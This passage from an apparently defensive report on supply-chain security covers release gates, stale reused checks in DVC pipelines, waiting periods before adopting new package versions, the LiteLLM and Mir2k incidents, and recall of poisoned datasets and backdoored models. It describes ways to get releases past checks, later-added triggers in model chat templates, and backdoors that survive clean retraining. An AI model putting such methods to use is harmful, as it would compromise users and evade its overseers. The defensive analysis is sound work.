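Their gate releases a version only if the team built it under the current policy and every required check has a valid record. It is fail-closed, so it holds the release whenever a record is missing or breaks a condition. A separate program, the planner, selects which checks to run again. The gate doesn't use the planner's output, so a bug in the planner can delay a release but can't let one through without a required check.

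The researchers tried nine ways of getting a release through on bad evidence, such as presenting a test of the old dataset, editing a failed result after signing, or submitting a high-risk system as a low-risk one. Their gate stopped eight. A gate that only verified signatures and the policy version stopped three, and a gate that allowed a release whenever all the scheduled checks passed stopped one.

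The ninth case passed all three gates. Someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups of people, but the policy didn't list that definition among the test's inputs. If D is the set of listed inputs and D* is the set of inputs that can change the result, reuse is safe only when D* ⊆ D. The fourth condition compares only the digests of inputs in D, so it can't detect a change to an input missing from D.

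### What the 714 pipelines showed

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how often the list is incomplete, using the public history of 714 pipelines built with Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool. DVC users list the inputs of each step, and DVC reruns a step only if a listed input or the step's definition has changed. The researchers treated each step as a check and its output as the evidence, then searched 38,083 commits (saved changes) for steps that DVC would have skipped even though code or settings those steps used had changed.

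Reuse avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of commits at least one reused result was out of date. This happened in 218 pipelines (31%).

The usual cause was carelessness about code, where someone edited a file that a step's script imports but nobody had listed that file as a dependency. Code accounted for 88% of the affected commits and settings for the rest. Evaluation steps, which produce the results a gate would rely on, had the highest share of out-of-date reused results, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

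Many of these changes were harmless. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found that 36 involved a real missing input, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the result. That works out to about 1.2% of all commits. They also tried to run 40 affected steps before and after the change. Only three gave a usable comparison, and one of those produced a different output, so the 1.2% estimate is based mostly on the researchers' reading of the code.

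One serious case came from the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which publishes the pipeline it uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024 a one-line correction changed how its evaluation script limited very low estimates before calculating measures of fairness between properties. The pipeline didn't list the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old figures. In the replay, out-of-date results were reused in 83 of the 264 commits before the office listed its scripts as inputs that August, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

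The researchers compared several rules for deciding what to run again.

| Rule | Steps run again | Commits with out-of-date reuse | Same, counting package changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and package lists | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Run everything after an unexplained change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

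The last column matters most for supply-chain attacks. It counts every change to a project's package list or container recipe as one that could affect the result. Many of these changes have no effect, so 13.2% probably overestimates real errors. But a poisoned package arrives as this kind of change, and a gate can't separate harmless updates from harmful ones in advance. Adding both imported code and package lists is the best choice for the e-mail company because it still avoids nearly three quarters of the work.

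Another option is to repeat a random sample of the reused checks. If a team repeats a share ρ of them, a missing input that matters in n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, assuming that a repeat would expose it. With ρ = 10% and 20 releases, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But in the replay, repeating 10% of the checks and adding each missing input when it was found cut the number of affected commits by at most 22%, because people kept creating new files and forgetting to list them. Listing imported code automatically from the start cut the number by 87%.

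These are public projects, including coursework, and few of their commits were real releases. A company may keep better lists. The figures are also lower bounds in one respect, because the analysis couldn't detect files that the code located while running.

### Waiting periods

Pinning keeps new versions out, but a team has to upgrade eventually. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, bars the team from taking any version until it has been public for some days. It works if somebody discovers the malware in a version before the wait ends.

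Malicious versions of hijacked packages are usually removed within days. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for no more than 2.5 days. Waiting one day before adopting a new release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a similar count by William Woodruff, who found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

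Both counts include only attacks that people noticed and wrote about, mostly on popular packages. A malicious package that is obscure can go unnoticed for much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A backdoor in a model's weights could also easily outlast any reasonable waiting period, since it doesn't crash anything or contact a strange server until someone triggers it.

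Support for waiting periods has spread quickly since September 2025.

| Tool | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| pip, uv, Poetry (Python) | Optional |
| Conda | Under discussion, but its relative Mamba has a cut-off option |
| npm, Yarn, Bun (JavaScript) | Optional |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | One day by default |
| Dependabot (proposes updates on GitHub) | Three days by default |
| Renovate (proposes updates) | Three days for npm packages in its recommended settings |

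Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm skips its default one-day wait for new releases if no older version fits the request, but recent versions of pnpm enforce a wait that the user has set explicitly.

Few projects set a cooldown before Dependabot applied one by default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64% were seven days, which may partly reflect warnings from zizmor, a popular security checker, about anything shorter.

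None of these settings covers models from a hub, so the e-mail company would have to build the wait into its gate. The wait should count from the day the digest first reached the gate, because other dates can mislead. For GitHub build steps, Dependabot counts from the date of the commit behind a tag, so a tag made 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. A repository's creation date can also mislead, because an account can create an empty repository and upload malware to it later. KIberblick reports that the Mir2k account had set up twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`.

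### LiteLLM and Mir2k under a seven-day wait

The malicious LiteLLM packages were on PyPI for about two and a half hours in March and about an hour and three quarters in October. A seven-day wait would have avoided both if it had applied to every installation. A setting in one project's configuration doesn't cover a developer who types `pip install litellm` somewhere else, and a setting for pip doesn't stop a server from fetching the container image tagged `latest`. The company's internal mirror is a better place to enforce the wait, because every download passes through it.

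Mir2k is a harder case for a waiting period. The attacker uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November and added the trigger to both on 26 November. A one-day wait would have ended on 23 and 25 November, so a reviewer who looked only at the chat templates would have found nothing wrong. A seven-day wait would have ended on 29 November and 1 December, after Düzgün published the Malspark findings on 27 November. It would have worked, but only because Malspark happened to scan the hub on the day the attacker added the trigger. If the attacker had waited another two weeks to add it, the seven-day wait would probably have ended without any warning.

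Once the company has approved a model, only a pin to the approved commit or digest protects against a trigger added later. Suppose the company approved the first model on 24 November. If its servers refer to the model by name, they will get the new template and its PowerShell line at the next download, whereas pinned servers will keep the old file. The pin also preserves anything missed at the gate, such as the dormant trojan at the end of this file.

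MITRE lists the rug pull as a separate technique, AML.T0109. *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* explains that teams tend to examine a component most carefully when they first consider it, and that an attacker can avoid this scrutiny by making the component malicious later. The gate should therefore treat each new revision as a new artifact and rerun all the checks. Comparing the new revision with the approved one also helps. With Mir2k, this comparison would have led a reviewer directly to the template.

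Package managers can make a comparison that takes less work. An optional pnpm setting refuses a release whose publication evidence, such as an attestation, is weaker than an earlier release's. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, it flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. A one-day wait kept out more than twice as many. The pnpm check missed the March LiteLLM packages because the project had published no attestations before the attack. It would probably have missed the October release too, which came from the usual pipeline with the usual evidence.

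### Late fixes and free riders

A waiting period delays security fixes too. Datadog points out that it also doesn't protect against accidental flaws in versions people already use. Once a flaw is public, attackers know about it too, and a week is a long time to leave it unpatched.

The usual solution is to exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot lets security updates skip it, and also switches off pnpm's and Yarn's own waits for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has a security advisory against it. An exemption should require a published advisory that names the fixed version, because anyone can call a release a security fix.

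The exception should also cover only one exact version. In Santos-Grueiro's example, pnpm's evidence rule blocked version 0.30.3 of axios, a popular JavaScript package. This was a legitimate release that the maintainers had published by hand. Exempting the whole package would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4, yet 290 of the repositories in the study exempted whole packages.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install malware first and get hurt. This is partly right, since the March LiteLLM malware came to light because it crashed the machine of someone who had installed it. But LiteLLM's own team noticed the October release, and a scan found the Mir2k models. If everyone waited a week, fewer people would discover malware by accident, but scanners would have a week to check releases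 before anyone installed them.

The essay proposes that package indexes hold every new release for a few days before making it public, with quick reviews for urgent fixes. The Debian Linux project similarly holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A central queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods and alert maintainers to releases they hadn't made. This seems better, although the index would have to pay for the reviews. Until the main indexes adopt it, a company still has good reason to keep its own waiting period.

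ActiveState, a software vendor, quotes Datadog's warning that patient attackers may delay their malware until the wait is over. But malware that stays inactive for a week steals nothing during that week, and scanners can find it before it activates.

### Recalling a bad artifact

When an approved artifact turns out to be bad, the company first withdraws its approval by adding its digest to a blocked list that the mirror, the registry and the admission controller all use. This prevents new uses but doesn't stop a container that is already running, because the admission controller checks containers only when they start.

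Then the company has to find everything built from the artifact, and an AI BOM is most useful for this step. Suppose the labelled dataset `7a3e…` was poisoned.

1. The company searches its AI BOMs for `7a3e…` and finds the e-mail sorter, `90bd…`.
2. It searches for `90bd…` and finds a second model, which a colleague fine-tuned from the sorter to spot urgent complaints.
3. It searches for that model's digest, and continues until a search finds nothing new.
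4. It looks up where each affected model is running.

A search by name misses renamed copies, and a search by digest misses any model whose AI BOM lists the digest as "unknown". The company has to treat models with incomplete records as possibly affected.

It also has to look for the files themselves. KIberblick advises searching servers, model caches and internal registries. Package mirrors can keep bad copies too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main mirrors of PyPI, probably in part because a mirror doesn't always delete what the original index has removed.

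What comes next depends on the artifact.

| What was bad | Go back to | What else the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A package that steals credentials | A version from before the attack | Replace every secret the machine could reach |
| A model file with a hidden program | A clean file from a trusted publisher | Check whether the program ever ran, and rebuild the machine if it did |
| A poisoned dataset | A model trained before the dataset arrived | Retrain without it |
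| A backdoored base model | A different base | Retrain every model descended from it |

Reinstalling an older package isn't enough if the malware has already run. After the October attack, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* told affected users to delete the malicious files before installing version 1.106.2, because the installer would otherwise start the malware again. It also told them to replace all the secrets the machine had access to. Cornelißen describes malware that collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, the tokens of AI coding tools and the model-service keys in LiteLLM's database. The company should replace these secrets from a different, clean computer, and do so quickly, because the thieves were trying out stolen credentials within hours.

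KIberblick also warns against deleting files before the security team has decided whether it needs them as evidence. Even stopping the Mir2k trojan is risky, because it marks itself as essential to Windows, so ending it crashes the machine. Finding no trace of an attack doesn't prove that none took place.

An older version needs a valid approval too, because its evidence may have expired or someone may have since found a flaw in it. The company should keep at least one earlier version of each important model and recheck it from time to time, so that a safe fallback is available.

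A model that has learned from a poisoned dataset is still compromised after the dataset is deleted, because the effect is in the model's weights. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove that effect. In the poisoning experiments led by Souly, such training weakened one backdoor only slowly. The company therefore has to start again from a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data. For the e-mail sorter, it would go back to the downloaded base model, remove the bad examples and repeat a short fine-tuning run. If the poison was in the base model's own training data, the company can't remove it and has to choose another base.
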